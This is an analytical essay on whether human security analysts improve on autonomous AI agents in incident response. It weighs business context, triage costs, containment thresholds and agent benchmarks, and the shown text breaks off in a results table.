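# Do human analysts add value over autonomous AI in incident response?

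## What analysts and AI agents each know in an incident

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and repairing a suspected attack on an organisation's computer systems. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) does most of this work. A SOC is a team of analysts, either in-house or at an outside monitoring company, who watch for alerts. They get more alerts than they can read. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* cites a survey by Dropzone AI which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated. Dropzone sells AI agents to address this problem. These systems investigate alerts with tools such as log database searches, and in some installations they also act on their conclusions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll by another vendor, Strike48, of 534 security and IT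 leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States in the second half of 2026. Of these, 74% had deployed agents, up from 36% in May.

An agent reads a machine's records faster than any person, but it may not know that the company is launching a product tonight or that a supplier is replacing the servers this weekend. The question is whether analysts who know such things can improve the agent's decisions without the live data in front of them.

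### One alert, from detection to recovery

The current incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It groups the work under three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. It defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, and an incident as an event that endangers systems or data without lawful authority or breaks security policy. Most of the early effort goes into deciding whether an event is an incident.

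Eye Security's *Insights from the SOC* (2025) describes an ambiguous alert. A Windows machine downloaded a script from an outside address, ran it in PowerShell (Windows' built-in command language) with the usual restriction on scripts switched off, and scheduled it to run again. Both malware and some maintenance tools install themselves this way.

The first step is detection, in which software compares telemetry (the records machines produce about their own activity) with a set of rules and raises an alert when a rule matches. In the PowerShell case, the detection engine rated the activity malicious with 85% confidence. An agent usually starts work only after the alert, but analysts are involved earlier. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), based on interviews with 21 practitioners from seven centres, found that analysts write the rules, choose the data sources and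 adjust the thresholds.

Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it or investigate further. Junior analysts traditionally do this and pass harder cases to senior colleagues. An AI agent can also do it, and Velisaris describes one that IBM uses in the security services it sells in *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*. The agent writes a list of tasks and checks whether it knows what kind of machine the alert concerns. If it doesn't, it sends other agents to check the inventory and vulnerability systems. It may conclude from the machine's name and place on the network that the machine is a workstation and not a server. This matters because an automatic rule may allow the agent to disconnect workstations but not servers.

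Investigation then establishes what happened, in what order, and on which machines. Agents have their clearest advantage here, since the job consists largely of queries. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), by an author from the vendor Exaforce, describes how the company's agent traced suspicious activity on a customer's cloud account to the internet address of a workspace that employees shared. The customer's team could quickly confirm this harmless explanation instead of spending hours on the search. In the PowerShell case, the analyst instead asked whether this was the customer's own maintenance script, whether the machine had a maintenance window, and whether the user was allowed to run administrative scripts. The analyst recognised a tool that the customer's IT provider used, and needed five minutes to confirm it. Eye Security,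 which sells monitoring by human analysts, concludes that no AI could have done the same, but the AI in its example is a detection engine that scores patterns. An agent with access to the maintenance calendar and the list of permissions would have been a fairer comparison.

Containment limits the damage of an attack, for instance by isolating a machine or disabling an account. An agent with the right permissions can do either with one command. Deciding when to do it is harder. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to weigh a quick return to normal against the value of watching the attacker for longer. In *AgentSOC*, a research design from 2026, the agent itself weighs security against business cost before it picks a response, though the paper leaves final responsibility in today's centres with analysts. Some analysts have less power to contain an attack than an agent might. One analyst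 at an outside monitoring company told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications.

During recovery, an agent may be able to start restoring the affected systems. Under the guidance, though, responders should first consider how much the recovery work will disrupt operations, which depends on what the organisation is doing that day. Designated people should also handle reports to regulators and the police, with management's approval.

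### Two bodies of knowledge

Telemetry covers logins, network connections, running programs and much else. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports that some large companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Nobody reads that many events, so an analyst without an agent sees only the small part that a query returns, and has to think of the query first.

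Business context is anything an organisation knows about its plans, people, systems and priorities that changes the right decision about an alert. Some of it is in inventories, calendars and change tickets, where an agent can find it if someone has connected the agent to them. The rest is in contracts, email threads and people's heads. In official guidance, Nelson and colleagues already recommend that organisations feed asset inventories into the analysis of alerts. More of this context becomes available to an agent as people connect it to more systems.

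Analysts don't automatically know what others in their organisation know, either. One analyst whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had seen a flood of ICMP traffic, the messages that network devices use to test connections. The networking team sat at the next desks and had no idea what it was. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone. In the same researchers' survey, 15 of 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for judging an alert.

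### The four outcomes of triage

An alert comes from an attack or it does not, and whoever does the triage closes it or escalates it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Closed as harmless | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Missed attack: the attacker carries on | Caught attack: the response can begin |
| No attack | False positive, correctly closed | False positive, wrongly pursued: lost time, or a legitimate system cut off |

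A false positive is an alert raised when there is no attack. A missed attack is a real attack that either raised no alert or raised one that somebody closed. An analyst who reviews alerts can help only with the second kind of missed attack. The retailer Target had a failure of this kind in 2013. Its new detection tool found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

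Almost all alerts belong in the bottom row of the table. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large organisation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

How much context helps with a false positive depends on its cause. Some come from bad rules. Analysts complained to Alahmadi and colleagues about rules that rely on internet addresses, which get reassigned, and about rules written so loosely that they match all sorts of activity. Fixing such rules doesn't require knowing the company's plans. In a benign trigger, by contrast, the rule matches exactly what it should, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, an outdated version of Java raises a correct alert, but a firm with old software that depends on it may have decided to accept the risk. One interviewee said of benign triggers that the activity "just manifests in the same way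 as particular malware would". An analyst's context should help most with these alerts, because the difference between legitimate and malicious activity can lie in who asked for it and why, which more telemetry may not show.

Another interviewee put false positives at 99% of alarms, and the researchers conclude that most of these were benign triggers. Both claims rest on interviews, though, so a count would help establish how common benign triggers are.

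### What it means to add value

Suppose a company installs an agent, keeps its analysts to check the agent's verdicts, and gets better results than the analysts did alone. The agent may account for the whole improvement, and might have done even better without the analysts, so the result does not show that they add anything.

The proper comparison is with the agent alone, on total cost:

Total cost = harm from missed attacks + harm from cutting off legitimate activity + harm done while a decision waits + the cost of analysts' time

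In an invented example, analysts alone cost the company 100 in a month, the agent alone costs 60, and the two together cost 70. The combination costs 30 less than analysts alone, but human review makes the result 10 worse than the agent alone. To add value, analysts would have to bring the combined figure below 60. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Where the agent is better than the analysts, the harder part of that test is beating the agent. If Dropzone's survey is roughly right, more than half of alerts have gone unexamined without an agent, which is another reason to distrust the comparison with analysts alone.

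### Degrees of autonomy

"Human review" covers very different arrangements. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, grades a system's autonomy by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size, its fluency or the number of agents working together. An agent that writes an excellent diagnosis but waits for a human to decide what to do has little autonomy by this measure.

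Under approval before action, or "human in the loop", the agent prepares a step but takes it only if a person agrees. Under supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", the agent acts without waiting for approval, within limits that people have set, while they watch and can stop or reverse the action. Under full autonomy, the agent acts and people learn of it afterwards or not at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defines the top of its scale for security actions this way.

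The difference in what happens by default matters most at three in the morning, when analysts may be slow to respond. It also affects how useful late context is. A veto that arrives after the action still helps if the action is easy to undo, such as isolating a laptop, but helps much less if a production line has already stopped.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. It recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos similarly says in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity* that people should be able to interrupt any automated response that could affect essential systems, and should review the agent's decisions especially carefully in the first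 90 to 180 days. In Strike48's poll, 47% of teams had people carry out the agent's actions or approve them beforehand, 23% let agents act within defined limits, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy.

### The argument for human review

The case for keeping an analyst in the decision has five premises.

1. Business context changes the right decision on some alerts.
2. The agent lacks that context when it decides.
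3. The analyst has it, and has it in time.
4. The analyst uses it well, which means overriding the agent (replacing its verdict with another) when the context bears on the case and leaving the verdict alone when it does not.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in delay, attention and missed attacks.

The argument needs all five premises, and the first four quickly reduce the number of alerts where an analyst can help. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 alerts come in and context would change the right decision on 100 of them. The agent lacks the context in 50 of those, and the analyst has it in time for 25 and uses it well in 20. Every premise would be true to a respectable degree, and reviewing all 1,000 alerts would improve 20 decisions. The net benefit would be smaller, because analysts sometimes override correct verdicts and reviewing the other alerts takes time and causes delay. The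 review may still be worthwhile if one of the 20 decisions kept a hospital system online. It may also be possible to find most of the 20 without reading the rest.

### Who argues for and against autonomy

Many of the people who argue about this in public sell something that depends on the answer.

Curt Aubley heads Sevii, which sells autonomous defence. His *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) is subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash". In a column for SC Media, he calls for defenders to respond at machine speed "without a human in the loop", although he also describes the systems as "human-guided". An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, calls the human in the loop a "catastrophic bottleneck" and says that a 20-minute wait for approval is "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker. Kevin Mandia, whose new company Armadin is built on autonomous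 defence, told the Wall Street Journal, "You can't have a human in the loop". Berrey (2025) quotes this remark in *Speed Is a Trap* and disagrees with it. These advocates of autonomous defence don't deny that analysts know useful things, but they reject the fifth premise because they think the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of that knowledge.

IBM's Velisaris disputes the second premise. He agrees that "context is paramount" and that human analysts are good at supplying it, but argues that agents can now gather it themselves. He wants analysts to work like airline pilots, who let the machine fly but step in when something unusual happens. Although he sells the service, he writes that it is "still unknown" whether AI will let analysts work this way.

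Ibrahim (2026), in *The autonomous SOC*, argues that there is "no universally 'correct' decision" without an understanding of the organisation. Blocking an unusual application may stop a breach one day and interrupt a critical process another. Ibrahim is a sales executive at Exabeam, which sells software to security teams, and he favours human supervision of AI over human approval of every action. Eye Security, which sells the services of its analysts, says that "context determines everything" and has them make every decision to escalate or contain. Huntress also sells analysts' services. It gives well-understood cases to AI and the most novel ones to people, an approach that its *Human-Led AI in the SOC* advertises as "smarter than autonomous". Steve Durbin of the Information Security Forum, an industry association, has no such product to sell. In *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber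 Defense*, Durbin (2026) is "extremely skeptical" of the sales pitches for autonomous defence.

Some positions fit neither camp. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, written about national defence, calls for autonomy only in decisions where speed settles the outcome, and accepts that "humans add real value" where judgment and context count. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 rejects the argument from speed altogether. He points out that self-spreading attacks are years old, and argues that the defences against even the fastest of them do not require AI. If he is right, the usual reason for removing the analyst is much weaker, but that alone does not show that the analyst improves the decision.

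Analysts also have an obvious stake in the answer. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems could not carry out detection and first analysis alone. But they answered in or before 2022, and only two reported using tools based on machine learning, so they were judging an earlier generation of tools. Research on newer tools has not settled the dispute either. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small number had tested their systems in working security centres.

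## How business context changes a security decision

The case for human review starts from the premise that business context changes the right decision on some alerts. Yavin, Zadok and colleagues (2026), researchers at the vendor Sola Security, propose a test for business context in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain*: a fact counts if two systems with identical configurations would call for different judgments depending on it. Their example is a storage bucket, a container for files in a cloud service, that a scanner has flagged as publicly readable. In one company the bucket holds the files of a public website, and the finding is noise. In another it holds payment exports, but someone has formally accepted the risk to allow a supplier's temporary integration, and the right verdict is that the risk is under control. The example isolates the effect of business context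 a little less cleanly than they suggest. The second bucket is safe partly because no public route leads to it, and an agent could learn that from the network configuration, although it couldn't find the sign-off there.

Local knowledge also seems to help people. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a 2015 study in which Ben-Asher and Gonzalez used a simulated intrusion detector to test what helps people judge alarms. General security expertise helped, but knowledge of the particular network improved accuracy more. That knowledge is broader than business context, so the result supports the premise only indirectly.

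*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams narrow their detection rules, reports that one working security centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched activity with a business justification. Another 27% were attack attempts that compromised nothing, and true attacks were very rare. The figures appear to come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, a paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues that names the same three groups in its title. Business context would have changed the decision on fewer than half of the alerts, because analysts can close many benign triggers without knowing the explanation, for instance when the same alert fires every morning.

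### Probability and cost

Business context can change the probability that an activity is an attack. A large overnight copy is less suspicious if the finance department is moving its archive that weekend, and more suspicious if the owner of the copying account resigned on Friday.

Business context can also change the cost of a response. Disconnecting a web server costs a retailer little at four in the morning on an ordinary Tuesday but a great deal an hour before a sale opens. This difference doesn't depend on whether an attacker is on the server, so an analyst can know something useful about the cost without knowing anything about the attack.

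An analyst's explanation of an event is easier to check than an estimate of what downtime would cost the business. If an analyst says that files were copied to archive them, an agent can look up whether they went to the archive server, but no log records what an hour offline would cost.

### A product launch

When a launch goes well, thousands of people request the same pages within minutes, so the server slows down and some requests fail. A denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a site so that real users cannot reach it, leaves much the same traces. Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling Web-server Flash Events*, warn that people can mistake a surge of real visitors for an attack.

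Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, used only server logs to try to distinguish surges of legitimate visitors from attacks. They had logs of two such surges, one from a site where viewers played along with a television show and the other from a site that published the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The television show's site received 71% of a day's 13 million requests in 100 minutes. For attacks, they used logs of password guessing and of Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001 by sending malformed requests to web servers.

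The researchers grouped visitors' addresses into clusters that lie close together on the internet. During the surges, 42.7% of the clusters active on the television site had visited it before, as had 82.9% of those on the Chilean site. In the four Code Red logs that allowed the same comparison, the share ranged from zero to 14.3%. A surge of real visitors comes largely from the big networks that supply a site's everyday visitors, whereas a worm's requests come from whatever machines it has infected. Real visitors also made fewer requests each as the server slowed, because they had to wait for pages to load, while infected machines kept to a fixed rate. Jung and colleagues proposed that an overloaded server use these two differences to choose which requests to drop.

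On this evidence, a machine could do much of the work without information about the television schedule, but the evidence is thin. The four Code Red logs contain only 414 malicious requests in total, and these came from a worm looking for servers to infect, not a deliberate flood. Attack traffic has also become harder to recognise. *Tanchun* (2026) compares five recent attacks, recorded by a large vendor's filtering equipment, with ordinary web traffic from a public archive. Measured one connection at a time, attacks and ordinary visits overlapped heavily, because modern attackers can send legitimate requests at a low rate on each connection. They overlapped even though the two sets of traffic came from different networks, which would normally make them easier to separate. *Tanchun* rules out only analysing connections one by one, so patterns across many connections, like those in the 2002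 study, may still distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic.

An analyst who knows about the launch can check whether the traffic fits it. If the marketing department has advertised one page for nine o'clock, a surge on that page at nine fits, but a surge on the login page at two does not. Some surges are unplanned, however, such as those that follow a mention on another popular site, and Jung and colleagues note that owners of planned events often misjudge the demand. The launch calendar also doesn't help if an attack arrives while real visitors are on the site, because the server must then separate malicious requests from legitimate ones, and only telemetry can help with that.

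The launch also changes how much harm a wrong decision would do. Jung and colleagues concede that their rule is biased against visitors from small networks, which are less likely to have visited before. On a normal day, that bias may be acceptable if the rule keeps the site up. At a launch in a new country, many visitors from unfamiliar networks are the customers the company hoped for. An outage would also do more harm that day, so the launch may not change the decision about a suspected flood much. For suspected data theft from the same server, the launch makes disconnecting the server more harmful but barely affects the loss from the theft, so it can matter much more to that decision.

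### A merger

After a merger, technical staff copy mailboxes and databases from one company to the other, create accounts in bulk, and hand out temporary administrator rights. Employees start to log in from offices that have never appeared in the records. CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), a joint advisory by the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, lists signs of an intrusion that a merger also produces, including a substantial increase in database reads, wider permissions on an account, and logins from odd places at odd hours.

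Such signs are often innocent even without a merger. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of access to Amazon's cloud, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. Legitimate foreign travel caused about 38% of the false positives, automated software deployment 31% and after-hours maintenance by administrators 21%. The rate fell to 4.1% after the designers let employees declare trips in advance, scored the deployment accounts separately and added declared maintenance windows. The three causes had produced about 90% of the false positives, so these changes eliminated fewer than half of the ones they targeted.

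A merger can be an innocent explanation for bulk copying, but it may also attract attackers. The FBI's *Ransomware Actors Use Significant Financial Events and Stock Valuation to Facilitate Targeting* (2021) concludes that criminals very likely use mergers and acquisitions to choose victims and pressure them. They look for information that would hurt the victim's share price and threaten to publish it. Between March and July 2020, ransomware hit at least three publicly traded American companies during merger negotiations. Two of the negotiations were not yet public. Analysts also found that Pyxie, a type of remote-access malware, searched a victim's network for words such as "nasdaq" and the names of financial filings.

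Three companies are too few to show how much a merger raises the risk, and the FBI doesn't say how many companies negotiated mergers in those months without being attacked. Still, the notice describes a real motive, and the threat of publication makes a successful theft more expensive for the victim. An ongoing merger is therefore a poor reason to close an alert. An analyst would need to know which accounts are moving which data and where they are sending it.

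### A maintenance window

A maintenance window is an agreed period when an organisation's staff or a supplier can change its systems. The telemetry shows new services, disabled protections and scripts running with administrator rights. Eye Security's PowerShell alert looked like this, and turned out to have been triggered by a supplier's own tool.

it-daily's *What Attackers Do After Breaking In* describes an intrusion that looked like this too. The attacker used a freely available utility to install a cryptocurrency miner as a Windows service, so it would survive a restart. The attacker also created a new account and ran PowerShell commands without a visible window, bypassing the restrictions on scripts. Huntress, the security company that reported the case, says none of these steps is particularly unusual on its own. The number of changes to a single machine stood out. That clue is less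 useful during maintenance, because an upgrade can also make many changes to one machine in an evening.

When a machine behaves suspiciously, it helps to know whether anyone had scheduled a change to it for that time, and who was going to make it. Scheduled work also affects how much disruption containment causes. Isolating a server that users already expect to be down may cause almost none, but isolating it halfway through a database upgrade may break the database and prolong the outage.

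### A bulk copy in numbers

An invented example shows how much business context can change the estimated chance of an attack. An alert flags an account that is copying a large amount of data at night. Based on telemetry alone, the chance of an attack is 20%. An analyst then finds a record of a migration planned for that account at that hour. Such a record exists in 60% of harmless cases and 2% of attacks.

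In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such alerts, 200 are attacks and 800 are harmless. A migration record exists for 480 of the harmless alerts and 4 of the attacks. Finding a record therefore lowers the chance that an alert is an attack from 20% to 0.8% (4 of 484).

Now suppose that attackers know about migrations and time their work to them, so that a record exists in 30% of attacks. Of the 540 alerts with a record, 60 are now attacks, so the chance of an attack falls only to 11%. The analyst has read the same record correctly, but it is much weaker evidence. Better record-keeping wouldn't restore its strength. Even if staff filed a record for every harmless copy, the chance of an attack would still be 7%, because the record's value depends mostly on how rarely attacks have one.

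The absence of a migration record is also informative. If attackers ignore migrations, 196 of the 516 alerts without a record (38%) are attacks, assuming the search would have found any record that existed. AI agents can misinterpret an empty search result. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising an agent's investigation. When the agents searched for surrounding activity and found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from attacks. An agent that treated an empty migration calendar the same way would dismiss alerts that the missing record makes more likely to be attacks.

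### The threshold for containment

Whether 0.8% or 11% is low enough to leave the copy running depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of needless containment and *L* the loss that containment prevents if the attack is real. Containing the activity costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, since the company pays for a needless interruption only when there is no attack. Leaving it alone costs *p* × *L*. Containment is the cheaper choice when

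*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *C* is $50,000 and *L* is $1 million, the threshold is 4.8%. On launch day, when disconnecting the server would cost $500,000, the threshold rises to 33%.

Here *L* is the net saving from containment in a real attack, after subtracting the cost of the interruption. If the $1 million were instead the gross loss, and the interruption cost the same whether or not the attack was real, the threshold would be *C* / *L*. The threshold would barely change on an ordinary day (5%), but on launch day it would be 50%.

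ITWeb's *AI-enabled attacks* reports that the security company Sophos found in a 2026 survey that recovering from ransomware cost $1.7 million on average. With that as *L*, the thresholds would be 2.9% and 23%. But one act of containment rarely saves the cost of a whole attack, because the intruder may already be on other machines or may have been about to fail anyway. Containment prevents no loss in attempts like the 27% that compromised nothing. A realistic *L* for a single alert is therefore probably well below the cost of recovery, and the threshold correspondingly higher.

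The table applies the two thresholds to the bulk copy.

| What the analyst knows | Chance of an attack | Ordinary day (threshold 4.8%) | Launch day (threshold 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a migration | 20% | Contain | Leave running |
| Record found; attackers ignore migrations | 0.8% | Leave running | Leave running |
| No record; attackers ignore migrations | 38% | Contain | Contain |
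| Record found; attackers time their work | 11% | Contain | Leave running |
| No record; attackers time their work | 30% | Contain | Leave running |

Context is useful for the decision only when it moves the case across the threshold. On an ordinary day, the migration record does this if attackers ignore migrations, because it lowers the chance of an attack from 20% to 0.8%. If attackers time their work to coincide with migrations, the record cuts the chance almost in half, but the company should still contain the copy. On launch day, knowing about the launch is enough to reverse the decision, even though it provides no information about the copy. The company would then leave the copy running, so finding a migration record changes nothing, but finding that there is no record can reverse the decision again.

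On an ordinary day, a company that never checks for a migration record contains every one of these copies, and needless containment costs it an average of $40,000 per alert. If it checks and leaves copies with a record alone, the average falls to $20,000, including $4,000 from the few attacks it lets through. Checking therefore saves $20,000 per alert, before the cost of the analyst's time. If attackers time their work to coincide with recorded migrations, checking saves nothing. An analyst who still left every copy with a record alone would raise the average cost to $76,000, nearly double the cost of containing everything. Once 12% of attacks coincide with a recorded migration, the record is no longer a good reason to leave a copy alone.

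Two things limit how often context matters this much. First, most alerts start far below any plausible threshold for containment. If an alert has a 0.01% chance of being an attack, an innocent explanation saves someone from investigating it but doesn't change whether to disconnect a machine. Innocent explanations matter most for the minority of alerts that already look bad in the telemetry. Second, an analyst's knowledge is worth less when the available responses are inexpensive. If the company could pause just the one copying job for $5,000, the threshold would drop to 0.5%, and pausing the job would make sense even with the migration on record and a 0.8% chance of an attack.

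### Attackers who use the expected disruption

There is good evidence that attackers take advantage of the disruption expected around holidays. If they never took advantage of expected disruption, the 30% figure would be unfair to analysts. A CISA advisory lists three attacks from 2021: on an energy company going into the Mother's Day weekend, on a meat producer over Memorial Day, and on an IT company and its remote-management tool over the Fourth of July. The last one affected hundreds of organisations. According to the advisory, holidays appeal to attackers because defenders are at limited capacity for longer than usual.

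Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), based on a survey by a company that sells protection for identity systems, found that 78% of companies cut the staff of their security centre by half or more at weekends and on holidays, and that 52% of ransomware attacks came then. Those days make up somewhat less than a third of the year, so 52% would be a clear excess. However, Semperis also presents the figure as the share of organisations attacked at those times, which could include an organisation that was attacked several times but only once on a Saturday. The survey also found that 60% of attacks followed a major corporate event, which Semperis defines as a stock market flotation, a merger or acquisition, or a round of layoffs. Without knowing what share of companies that weren't attacked also had such an event, we can't conclude that attackers prefer to strike after one.

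The evidence is weaker still for maintenance windows. Neither the FBI nor CISA names an attack timed to one. Attackers can easily look up public holidays, but they would normally need access to the company's network, or a supplier's, to learn about a migration. They could have that access, since CISA warns that intruders can be present long before they lock any systems, and a stolen employee account may be enough to read the change tickets. The 30% figure is best read as a stress test.

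A loosely written record can fail even when attackers plan nothing, though. Suppose the ticket says only that a migration will take place this weekend. The weekend is 48 of the week's 168 hours, so if attacks were spread evenly across the week, 29% would coincide with the migration by chance, which is almost the share assumed for attackers who time their work. The more optimistic 2% is reasonable only if the record is narrow.

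A maintenance window can explain some of the activity inside it without authorising all of it. Before anyone relies on the ticket, it should match the alert on the account, host, action and hour. A ticket that names a migration account and two servers doesn't cover a copy by a payroll clerk or activity on a third server. Permission to copy files to the new archive doesn't cover sending them elsewhere or switching off malware protection, and work that should have ended at two needs a new explanation if it is still running at four. Strict matching will fail to clear some harmless copies, because people write sloppy tickets and work overruns, but it can still be worthwhile. If only 50% of harmless cases and 2% of attacks had a full match, finding one would still bring the chance of an attack down to 1%.

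The cloud access system that cut its false positives to 4.1% illustrates the danger of looser rules. It raises trust during declared maintenance windows, which an intruder could exploit if the extra trust isn't tied to particular accounts and actions. It also lets users file their own travel notices, so someone with a stolen account might be able to declare a trip that explains their own login.

Activity that fully matches the planned work can still be part of an attack. Eye Security's analyst trusted a supplier's tool, but the criminals in the July 2021 attack worked through the same kind of tool. An administrator can also do the planned work with a malicious file. The DFIR Report describes a July 2025 intrusion that began when a user looking for network-management software downloaded a malicious installer from a look-alike site. An intruder who has stolen the migration account can add a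 folder to the copy at the scheduled time and between the expected servers. Catching that requires comparing the copied files with the planned ones or calling the person running the migration.

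## Whether the context can be given to the agent

In the bulk-copy example, an analyst found the record of a migration. An agent connected to the same change calendar could have found it too, and the analyst would then have added nothing. The second premise, that the agent lacks business context when it decides, therefore depends on where the organisation keeps that context. Software can query some of it, such as change tickets, asset lists and on-call rotas. Some is in documents and messages, some is only in people's heads, and a little is deliberately kept secret.

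### Tickets, asset lists and rotas

An agent can use a structured record once someone connects it to the system, gives it permission to read, and tells it when to look. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that works this way. Its tools fetch the surrounding logs and the record of the user or machine behind an alert. The team can return a verdict of "benign positive" when the trigger was benign.

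The researchers, most of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, scored each design from 0 to 1. The score falls when a system misses alerts that need action or flags alerts that don't. A single model that saw only the alert scored 0.61. A single model with the tools scored 0.66, and the team of agents with the same tools scored 0.78, so organising the work better helped more than access to the tools did. The test doesn't isolate the effect of business context, because the tools supplied logs and records together. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes closer to isolating it. Withholding details such as a person's role, team and working hours cut the share of attacks that one model caught from 0.30 to 0.21, with no change in false positives.

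Sometimes the only context an agent needs is one line in an asset list. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) includes a case in which a machine inside a company's network probed other machines for four hours and set off 15 alerts. Without context, that activity deserves an investigation, but the case is trivial once the agent can see that the asset database lists the machine as the company's own vulnerability scanner.

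An agent with access to the context can still reach the wrong verdict. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed patterns from past incidents in controlled cloud environments at Amazon Web Services. Their 319 harmless cases included deliberately public files and access by a partner company. The agent recognised 73.4% of these correctly and raised a false alarm on the other 85. The researchers put experienced analysts at 70–80%, but that range comes from general operational data, not from the same cases. They also built every harmless case so that an investigation would find clear evidence of innocence, so the benchmark can't test context that only people hold. Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark has a similar gap, because its agents look for evidence in telemetry.

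An agent must also work out which records to open. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to imitate analysts' choices of what to look at in past investigations and suggest similar information for new alerts. In a trial with 13 people who were not security analysts, it raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. But the assistant learned from simulated analysts, and its "context" consisted of features of network traffic, such as packet counts, so the trial doesn't show whether an assistant could learn when to check a maintenance calendar.

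Connecting an agent to these systems is mostly ordinary engineering, but it is harder to make up for records that nobody wrote. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade press article, describes companies where administrators install software first and report it later. If the same new service appears on ten servers, the agent has no ticket to compare it with, so it either keeps raising alarms or eventually mistakes an attack for engineering work. Antipov also warns that a company may not know what each server does or who is allowed to switch it off. He offers opinion rather than data, but the problem is plausible.

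In the bulk-copy example, missing migration records cost the company an average of $16,000 per alert. 60% of harmless copies had a record, and the company needlessly contained the other 320 in every 1,000 alerts, at $50,000 each. If staff recorded 90% of harmless copies, and attacks were still as unlikely to have a record, the average would fall to $4,000. An analyst who happened to know of half the unrecorded migrations would instead reduce it only to $8,000, before the cost of the analyst's time.

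### Policies, reports and messages

Documents are harder to use than tickets, because an agent has to find the right sentence, decide whether it still holds and work out which system it concerns. To do this, Yavin and colleagues built a store of "organisational context", which they define as knowledge of what a company's systems mean to the company: who owns them, what they are for, what data they hold, which obligations apply to them and which risks someone has accepted. An agent can infer some of this from names and tags. The rest is written down elsewhere, such as in a sign-off or a team channel message that reads "we took over prod database operations last quarter". In their test for business context, a sign-off makes one of two identically configured storage buckets acceptable.

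Their system breaks documents down into claims, each with a single meaning, such as "the platform team manages the production databases". It stores every source for each claim, with the exact words, author, date, place in the document and period for which the statement holds. If the same claim appears in three documents, the system stores it once, with three sources, so deleting one document doesn't delete a fact that the others still support. It then links the claim to the machines or accounts concerned.

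The system calculates a claim's strength each time an agent asks for it:

Strength = *f*(number of sources, authority of the best source, date of the newest source, whether any source is still in force)

Only the best source for a claim counts towards its authority, so adding casual remarks to a signed policy doesn't lower it. But the researchers don't specify the function *f*, so it is unclear how the system would weigh a recent remark against an old policy. When all the sources for a claim have expired, the claim becomes dormant but remains available for inspection. When two sources disagree, the system keeps both claims and shows the agent the conflict.

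Yavin and colleagues tested the system on one live environment that spanned Amazon's cloud, the login service Okta, Google Workspace and the code host GitHub. To check the extraction, they had several AI models list 1,355 claims from six documents. The system recovered 80% of the listed claims, and 87% of the claims it extracted matched one on the list. Only 0.5% of the extracted claims had no support in the source text, so the system omits far more than it adds without support. The true share recovered may be lower than 80%, because the list would not include claims that all the models missed.

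They then gave an agent two tools, one to search the claims and one to query the live systems, and set it 78 tasks.

| Task | Number | Main result | Right document section found | Live query correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an old security finding no longer matches the live system | 30 | 0.97 noticed | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Judge whether a system complies with a policy | 32 | 0.83 correct | 0.82 | 0.78 |
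| Check a system against the architecture document | 16 | 0.86 correct | 0.88 | 0.75 |

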